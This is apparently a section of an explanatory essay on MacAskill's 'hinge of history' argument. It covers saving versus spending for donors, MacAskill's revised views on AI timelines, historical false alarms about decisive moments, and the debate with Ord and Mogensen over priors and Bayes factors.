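Suppose saving multiplies the good a donor can do by *g*, provided she still has the chance to act later. If the probability that she will have that chance is *p*, saving does more good than spending now only when *g* × *p* is greater than 1.

For a five-year wait, let *g* be 1.6, the result of 10% annual growth. Nobody can expect that rate to last a century, since it would multiply the money almost 14,000 times, so for a hundred-year wait, let *g* be 20. This combines a factor of about 2.7 from a fund that grows one percentage point a year faster than the world economy with a factor of about seven from later people's better knowledge. The five-year saver then needs *p* above 62.5%, while the hundred-year saver needs it above only 5%.

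| Outlook | *p* after 5 years | *g* × *p* | *p* after 100 years | *g* × *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lock-in, and a one in six risk of extinction per century | 99% | 1.6 | 83% | 17 |
| Gradual, partial lock-in | 90% | 1.4 | 67% | 13 |
| Sudden, complete lock-in, probably soon | 50% | 0.8 | 2% | 0.4 |

The probabilities in the last two rows are illustrative. The 67% is based on MacAskill's estimate that a third of the variance will disappear this century, and on the crude assumption that this means losing a third of all chances to act.

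Only sudden lock-in favours spending now, and even then the five-year result is close. If resources grew by 25% a year instead of 10%, *g* would be about 3, and saving for five years would be better despite the 50% chance of losing everything. A donor unsure whether the first or the last row was right would have to be about 96% confident in the last for spending now to beat saving for a century.

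But that calculation assumes that a dollar spent today does equal good in both cases. If sudden lock-in is coming, a dollar that improves the outcome might do far more good, because the effects would last for the whole future. If it does 100 times as much, spending now beats the hundred-year fund when the donor thinks sudden lock-in is more than about 21% likely, and beats the five-year fund when she thinks it is more than about 3% likely.

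So a modest belief in Bostrom's picture can justify spending now, but only for a donor who knows how to improve the outcome. If her efforts were as likely to do harm as good, the importance of the event would give her no reason to hurry. MacAskill's doubts about our present knowledge matter most here.

### How MacAskill has changed his mind

In the transcript of the 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours put MacAskill's discussion of his old view under the heading "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". He explained that he had relied on the outside view, which means judging a case by base rates and broad trends. This led him to the base rate argument and to the expectation that progress would keep to the steady pace of the past century. The inside view means studying how a particular process works and following the consequences, even when they break a broader trend. In early 2020,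 for instance, anyone who took the exponential growth of coronavirus infections seriously could see that ordinary life was about to change.

MacAskill said he had been informally checking which approach made better predictions. He said the inside view, as practised by certain people he knew, had done better on the pandemic, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and progress in AI. Some of those people had also invested based on their predictions and earned far more than the market. He also thought the evidence about AI had improved radically, since trends in computing power and algorithms were well documented and models did fairly well on tests of AI research.

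He also argued that unusual progress is likely soon because investment in AI is rising from a tiny share of the economy to quite a large one, which can happen only once. The next five or ten years should therefore bring more progress towards AGI than other decades. This argument has the same form as the one that economic growth cannot stay at its present rate, but the exceptional period is much shorter.

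The track record is weaker evidence than it may sound. MacAskill said he wished he had kept score more formally, and he acknowledged that superforecasters do not share many of his new views. He picked out a few successful predictions afterwards, which could exaggerate the skill of the people who made them. Those predictions were also about events, and someone who correctly predicts when AGI will arrive may still not know how to make it go well.

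He also did not deny the central premise of the inductive argument, that people become more influential as they learn more, though he was no longer confident that broad trends would continue. In 2026 he and Taylor still cited better understanding and growing resources as reasons to think that people could do more good if AI arrives later. Their paper compares how much good a person could do if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is.

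Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, so Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how good a future without a takeover would be, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible. Taylor's estimates were 0.21 if AI comes in 2027, 0.27 if it comes in 2035 and 0.14 if it comes in 2045. MacAskill's were much lower, at 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both sets of estimates peaked in 2035, mainly because of a greater danger of extreme concentration of power if AI comes very soon, and the greater influence of authoritarian governments, especially China's, if it comes late.

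On these figures, someone trying to prevent a takeover should concentrate on the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk by about 30% to 50% more in that case than in the 2035 case. Forethought concludes that experienced researchers who can start immediately probably meet this condition, but that donors should concentrate on dates nearer 2035, because large sums take time to spend well. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend dates around 2045. They call the paper a rough note, and say that if they had made the estimates on a different day, the shortest timeline might have come out best. None of these dates is more than about twenty years away, whereas MacAskill looked two hundred years ahead in his original case for saving.

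In the 2026 interview, MacAskill also argued against aiming directly for an ideal society. He thinks we don't know enough about what one would be like, and that fixing today's best guesses permanently could also fix mistakes we can't yet see. He would rather get society into a condition he calls "viatopia", from which it can work out where to go. His model is the American Constitutional Convention, which he thinks settled a process for making decisions and left room for experiment. He still expects later people to know better than we do, but he now sees this as a reason to spend resources today on making sure that they get to decide.

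## Did earlier generations have equally good reasons to think their time decisive?

MacAskill's inductive argument extrapolates from the growth of people's influence. Another inductive argument is that earlier generations often wrongly believed they were living at the decisive moment, so we are probably wrong to believe it too. The two arguments need different evidence, because influence could have risen or fallen since 1600 regardless of how many people wrongly thought their own time was decisive.

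The induction from past mistakes bears on the fourth condition, that the evidence for an exception must be better than people in earlier eras had for similar beliefs. To test it, we need to know what those people believed, why, and how things turned out.

### Five decisive moments

In the third century BC, Li Si urged the king of Qin, one of several warring Chinese states, to conquer the others at once. MacAskill quotes him as saying, "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages." Li Si warned that if the king waited, the rival lords would recover and form an alliance, and nobody would ever be able to annex their lands. MacAskill uses this as an example of salience bias, the tendency to overrate whatever is most vivid. But Li Si knew a good deal about the balance of power, and his immediate forecast was right. Qin defeated its last rival in 221 BC, and emperors ruled a more or less united China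 for much of the next two thousand years. He was wrong to think the chance would never return. The Qin dynasty collapsed after about 15 years, the country broke up, and the Han dynasty had reunited it by 202 BC.

Many early Christians expected the world to end soon. In his first letter to the Thessalonians, which dates from about AD 50, Paul described what would happen to "we who are alive" when Christ returned. He also advised unmarried Corinthians to stay single because the time was short. His evidence was testimony that Jesus had risen from the dead, an event he took to be the start of a general resurrection. The end did not come, and 2 Peter, a later New Testament letter, responds to mockery of the delay by saying that a thousand years are like a day to God, which made the forecast impossible to test. Yet their time did matter enormously, not for the reason they gave but because they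 were founding what is now the world's largest religion.

John Adams, later the second American president, made the more modest claim in 1787 that American institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years", and that if they began wrong, they would get back to the right path only by accident. MacAskill quotes this in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* and suggests that some of the founders may have been an exception to his rule that people at influential times knew too little to recognise that they were. Adams had studied the failures of many earlier republics, but nobody had measured how long constitutions last. So far he looks partly right. The constitution is still in force, and its compromises over slavery were very hard to undo, but Americans deliberately undid them through a civil war and three amendments.

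Fears about population were based on much better data. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the American biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines in that decade killed a small fraction of that number. Thomas Malthus had argued in 1798 that population always tends to outgrow the food supply, but he meant this as a law for every age, so he is a poor example of someone who thought his own time decisive.

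Von Foerster's forecast that world population would become infinite in November 2026 is the most useful case, because he had a measured trend. He and two colleagues fitted an equation to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years, with a typical error of about 7%. They calculated that Elizabeth I could have used the same equation to predict the date to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* contrasted von Foerster's "earnest and scholarly equations" with the revelations of a mystic.

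The equation worked until about 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), but it implied more than 25 billion people by 2020, about three times the real number. Population had grown because medicine, sanitation and better food supplies kept more children alive, and parents then began to have fewer children. In Newsbomb's *Ο κόσμος θα τελειώσει σε δύο εβδομάδες, Παρασκευή και 13* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster and Ehrlich were both right about the past and wrong about the future. Interia's *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026) points out that when the predicted day came, there were about 8.3 billion people, and dozens of countries were worried about falling birth rates.

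Von Foerster did not believe in his doomsday date. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, explains that he expected society to develop some control that would keep population within bounds. His forecast was partly a warning, and a warning that people act on can look like a false alarm afterwards. *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that researchers who met in Vienna on the predicted day debated whether warnings of catastrophe help prevent it or make matters worse. Von Foerster’s warning probably contributed little to the slowdown in population growth that began within a decade of it, which had mainly unrelated causes.

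The scientists who built the atomic bomb understood their danger better than anyone in the other four cases. In June 1945 James Franck and other scientists in Chicago warned the American government that its lead would last only a few years and that an arms race would follow. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Others made claims that the evidence didn't support. In 1960 the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some of the bombs would go off within ten years, but no country has used one in war since 1945.

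The atomic scientists who gave dates for a catastrophe were wrong, but those who thought that 1945 had opened a long period of danger may still be right. Parfit's hinge lasts for a few centuries, so on his view they lived in the same decisive period as we do, and their belief was not an earlier false alarm. In 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which some of the atomic scientists had founded, set its Doomsday Clock at seven minutes to midnight. In January 2026 it moved the clock to 85 seconds, though these settings are its experts' judgements rather than measurements.

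Li Si and Adams were right that something important was happening and that they could affect it, but wrong to think that nobody could change the result later. Forecasts that AI will lead to lock-in also depend on the result being permanent, and history gives more reason to doubt that than to doubt that AI matters. There would be less reason to doubt it if AI removed whatever undid earlier settlements, such as the deaths of rulers.

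### How today's evidence compares

Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, gives a current version of the belief that one's own time is decisive. He argues that AI systems reached the early stages of the singularity this year, and quotes the writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded". His evidence includes AI's results in mathematics and biology, and AI systems that can operate laboratory equipment remotely.

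Li Si, Paul and Adams had nothing like this, so today's evidence easily meets the fourth condition when compared with theirs. It does not so clearly meet it when compared with von Foerster's. His data covered two thousand years, while METR's record of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete covers only a few, although far more growth has happened in that time. World population did not quite double between 1960 and 1993, when his equation began to fail. The 50% time horizon doubled about ten times between the first ChatGPT and Claude Opus 4.6. But to reach Kokotajlo's threshold of a working year at 80% reliability, the horizon would have to double about nine more times from its early 2026 level, so the forecast extends the trend nearly as far again.

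Von Foerster's equation failed because the process behind it changed, and the past data gave no sign that it would. AI forecasters are in a slightly better position because they can name some things that would break their trend, such as the limit on how long companies can keep multiplying their spending on chips. The forecasters also have direct evidence of what AI can do now, including the mathematical results it has already produced, and this evidence does not depend on extrapolation. It shows that AI has become very capable, but not whether this is the moment that settles the long-run future.

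### Do people overrate their own time?

MacAskill thinks we should expect to overrate the importance of our own time, because present events are vivid, while we take past ones for granted and cannot picture future ones. People who want more work on extinction risk, as he does, would also be glad if others overestimated the danger, so they may exaggerate it without noticing. In the 2019 post he adds that people have often overestimated the danger of new technology, including trains, bicycles, nuclear power and many modern drugs. He admits these are only anecdotes and would love to see a study of how often people overreact and underreact.

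Researchers have used American diplomatic cables to test a related question, whether people can tell at the time what historians will later consider important. The State Department has released nearly two million cables from 1973 to 1979, and official historians chose 1,723 of them, or about 1 in 1,130, for the published record of foreign policy. The researchers scored how important the senders had thought each cable was, based on how they classified it and whether they marked it for senior officials. When tested on the cables from 1979, the score at its best setting picked out 17 cables that historians later chose and 753 that they did not.

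A high score therefore raised the odds that a cable was historic about 26-fold, but 98% of the high scores were false alarms. The diplomats judged fairly well, but so few cables turn out to matter that even good judges will mostly pick the wrong ones. A computer model that also used the text of the cables, and had learned from the historians' choices for earlier years, did much better, with 27 correct picks and 173 false alarms. A historic cable differs from a century that is influential in MacAskill's sense, but the difficulty of finding something rare is the same in both cases.

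People can also make the opposite mistake of seeing progress as ordinary when it is unusual by the standards of earlier history. One commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that the Roman poet Lucretius saw the inventions of Greece and Rome as a sign only that the world was young and its arts still developing. Isaac Newton similarly thought that comets repeatedly wiped out intelligent species, so the inventors of his own day were merely making up for lost time.

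It is also unclear whether most people have believed their own age special. Another commenter suspected that people in most past eras thought the world stood still or moved in cycles, whatever anyone did, and that they were right. Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, gives the example of the ancient Stoics, who had a scientific theory that worlds end in catastrophe as part of a recurring cycle. After Newton published his *Principia*, astronomers seriously considered that the solar system might be unstable, and work on this problem led to much of the following century's progress in mathematics. Both the Stoics and these astronomers had reasoned grounds to fear the end of the world, but no particular reason to expect it in their own lifetimes.

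Another commenter replied that religious movements expecting the end soon have been fairly common, but that belief in accelerating progress is recent and appeared alongside real, sustained progress. On this view, the inference from past mistakes depends on whether people expect an AI boom for the same reasons that sects expected the apocalypse, or for the reasons that scholars normally have for their opinions. Clark's evidence is mostly scholarly. But AI companies also have a commercial motive, and fear can help advertise a powerful product.

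### How often would a false alarm occur?

MacAskill compares the belief that we live at the hinge of history to dealing a pack of cards in perfect order. Every order is equally unlikely from a shuffled pack, but perfect order makes us suspect that nobody shuffled it. Likewise, if we conclude that we are living at the most influential time ever, we should suspect our reasoning.

He quantifies this with a Bayes factor, which measures how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the initial odds on the claim by this factor gives the odds after seeing the evidence. He assumes that people at the hinge of history would certainly have evidence that seemed to show they were there, and that people at any other time would have a 1% chance of having such evidence, so the Bayes factor is 100. The 1% would be right if people had such strong-seeming evidence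 in just one of the past hundred centuries.

He thinks this is generous to the hinge of history claim, since people might also have found such evidence in the times of Moses, Buddha and Muhammad, and during the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the world wars. If people would have found it in eight of the hundred centuries, the false-alarm rate is 8% and the factor is only 12.5. The factor falls further if people at the real hinge might fail to notice it, as Newton and Lucretius failed to notice unusual progress. If only half of them would notice, it halves.

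Someone who trusts today's measurements could reply that Paul's testimony is nothing like a trend in data, and that only alarms based on similar evidence should count. That removes most of the false alarms but also most of the centuries, because before about 1700 hardly anyone kept statistics that could have produced such an alarm. If population is the one measured false alarm in about three centuries, the rate is one in three and the factor is 3. Three centuries are far too few for a reliable rate, so the calculation shows only that we cannot count just the measured alarms and still divide by a hundred centuries.

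### Ord's prior and MacAskill's

The result also depends on the prior, the probability we give the claim before considering the evidence. In 2019 MacAskill supposed that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, until the last stars have formed. Its expected future is then at least 100 million years, or a million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for ours is 1 in a million. He raised it to 1 in 100,000 by considering only the first tenth of that period, because later centuries have less future left to influence. A Bayes factor of 100 then makes the probability about 1 in 1,000. To reach 1 in 10, the factor would have to be about 10,000, whereas a randomised trial that just meets the usual standard of statistical significance provides a factor of about 3.

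Ord replied in the comments that the argument's conclusion depends mostly on its prior, and that this prior is the wrong one. He thinks the probability should decline for more distant centuries, because extinction or lock-in can happen only once and may already have happened by then. He illustrated this with a rule from the French mathematician Laplace. The rule assumes that an event has the same unknown chance of happening in each period, and that every value from 0 to 1 is initially equally likely. If the event has not happened in *n* periods, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(*n*+2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a chance of 1 in 2,002 for the coming century.

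But Ord prefers to count people rather than years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so he treats the coming century as about a twentieth of human history, which raises the chance to roughly 1 in 20. A variant of Laplace's rule, which gives more weight to chances near 0 and 1, halves this to 1 in 40.

A third commenter averaged over several simple patterns, in which influence stays flat, rises, falls or peaks once. After allowing for earlier people's ability to affect later ones, this commenter gave a 2% chance that the most influential moment falls in the next ten centuries, or about 1 in 500 for each century. The table shows the probability from combining each prior with each of the three Bayes factors.

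| Prior for this century | Factor of 3 | Factor of 12.5 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (MacAskill, 2019) | 0.003% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 500 (average of simple patterns) | 0.6% | 2% | 17% |
| 1 in 40 (Ord, lower figure) | 7% | 24% | 72% |
| 1 in 20 (Ord, higher figure) | 14% | 40% | 84% |

The claim remains very unlikely with MacAskill's prior however we count the false alarms, but with Ord's, whether it is probable depends on that count. Ord added that even someone unsure which prior to use should assign the claim a substantial probability. If we give his prior of 1 in 20 a weight of only 10%, the combined prior is about 1 in 200, and multiplying the odds by 100 raises the probability to about a third.

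MacAskill's main objection is that Ord's prior is about whether a pivotal event, such as lock-in or extinction, happens this century, while his own is about whether we are at the most influential time. The event could be likely and still give us no influence, if we can do nothing about it and people a little later can. The 84% in the table is therefore not the probability that a donor should spend now. If there were a one in ten chance that people today are the best placed to affect the event, the 84% would become about 8%.

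Laplace's rule also gives absurd answers for superlatives. It implies that the first person who ever lived should have thought it 50% likely that she was the strongest person there would ever be, even if she knew that billions would follow. If only three people were ever going to live, their chances of being the most influential would add up to three-quarters, when they should add up to one because one of them has to be. The answer also changes with the starting date, which could be the origin of our species, of mammals or of industry. If we apply the rule separately to the lock-in of fascist values, Kantian values and so on, each gets the same probability as lock-in of any kind, which is inconsistent.

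Ord agreed that the rule does not suit superlatives when we know the size of the population. He used it for events that can happen only once, and said he would adjust it for narrower events to keep the probabilities consistent. He also argued that if next century were humanity's last, it would not be surprising for this century or the next to be the most influential. A prior that makes high influence almost impossible therefore does the same for near-term extinction or lock-in, and he doubted that we can almost rule those out without evidence about the dangers.

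Ord's own prior, measured in centuries, gave humanity only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting this far without a pivotal event. Ord conceded that this reflects poorly on the prior but did not think it ruled the prior out. A commenter suggested choosing how much to trust each prior before considering that no such event has happened yet, so that this fact can count against Ord's. Ord accepted that this would reduce or even eliminate the effect of giving his prior some weight.

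By the end, MacAskill and Ord disagreed less than their numbers suggest. MacAskill agreed that people early in history deserve a higher probability, but he thinks the reasons for this should be treated as evidence rather than built into the prior, and he later called Ord's proposal a red herring. Ord said his main point was only that the prior should decline over time, and that neither side could then win the argument from priors alone. This seems right, because the range of priors, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20, is so wide that the answer has to come from evidence about AI, extinction and lock-in.

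### Mogensen's correction

Mogensen found a mathematical problem in how MacAskill infers a tiny prior from a vast expected future. Let *N* be the number of people still to come, in millions. If we knew *N*, the chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/*N*. Since we don't, we have to average 1/*N* over the possible sizes of the future, weighting each by its probability, which gives E(1/*N*). In 2019 MacAskill instead divided one by the expected number of centuries, which has the form 1/E(*N*).

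The two can differ greatly. Suppose *N* is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000,000. Its expected value is about 500,000, so MacAskill's method gives a prior of about 1 in 500,000. But there is a 50% probability that *N* is 10, in which case the chance is 1 in 10, so the correct prior is about 1 in 20. A small chance of a short future can therefore keep the prior fairly high even when the expected future is very long.

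For whole centuries the effect is stronger. If there is a 10% chance that this century is humanity's last, then there is at least a 10% chance that it is the most influential one left, because no others would follow it if it were the last. But that 10% comes entirely from short futures. One commenter objected to Ord that the chance of high influence *and* a long future may still be tiny. MacAskill made a similar point in a note he added to his post in March 2020. He wrote that the prior is 1/*n* if civilisation lasts for *n* centuries, and that he wanted to assess the claim that ours is the most influential century and has an enormous future ahead of it.

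The correction still matters for anyone who hopes to prevent extinction, because they cannot treat the length of the future as fixed. They cannot conclude that their own century is unimportant just because the future they are trying to save is large. Ord made a related calculation using a prior that treats us as equally likely to live at any point in the sequence of all people. On this prior, a future ten times as large is a tenth as likely, so futures of every size contribute equally to the expected number of people. High influence over a huge future is then very improbable, but the number of people at stake compensates for the low probability.

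MacAskill's argument still fails if we include past people. About 100 billion people have lived, so the prior for being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. But only the comparison with later people matters to a donor, and MacAskill believes that we are more influential than everyone before us, so he already thinks we should set this low prior aside.

### Three features with one cause

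Fast growth, weapons that could end civilisation and the prospect of transformative AI all come from accelerating technology, so they are not independent reasons to think the present is special. MacAskill describes a period of fast growth as one in which people move faster through the space of possible inventions. Those inventions include dangerous weapons and AI. If the three reasons were independent, we could multiply their Bayes factors, and three factors of 10 would make 1,000. Because they share a cause, we can't simply multiply them.

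An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a decisive century always has all three features. Suppose also that technology accelerates in one in ten ordinary centuries, and that each feature has an independent 90% chance of appearing in those centuries and never appears in the others. Each feature then occurs in 9% of ordinary centuries, so on its own it has a Bayes factor of about 11. Multiplying the three factors gives almost 1,400. But all three features appear together in about 7% of ordinary centuries, so the correct factor is only about 14. Once we know that technology is accelerating, each further feature adds very little evidence that the century is decisive.

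The real arguments overlap even more, because both the expected acceleration in growth and most of the existential risk in Ord's estimate come from AI. Someone who adds up explosive growth, existential risk and short timelines is therefore counting the same forecast about AI three times, and if that forecast is wrong, all three arguments become weaker.

The features do not depend entirely on AI. If AI progress stopped tomorrow, nuclear weapons would still exist, biologists would still be learning to engineer pathogens, and the economy would still have grown much faster since 1800 than in any earlier era. But people in 1962 already had nuclear weapons and fast growth, so the case that the present is more decisive than 1962 has to rest mostly on what has changed since then in biology and AI.
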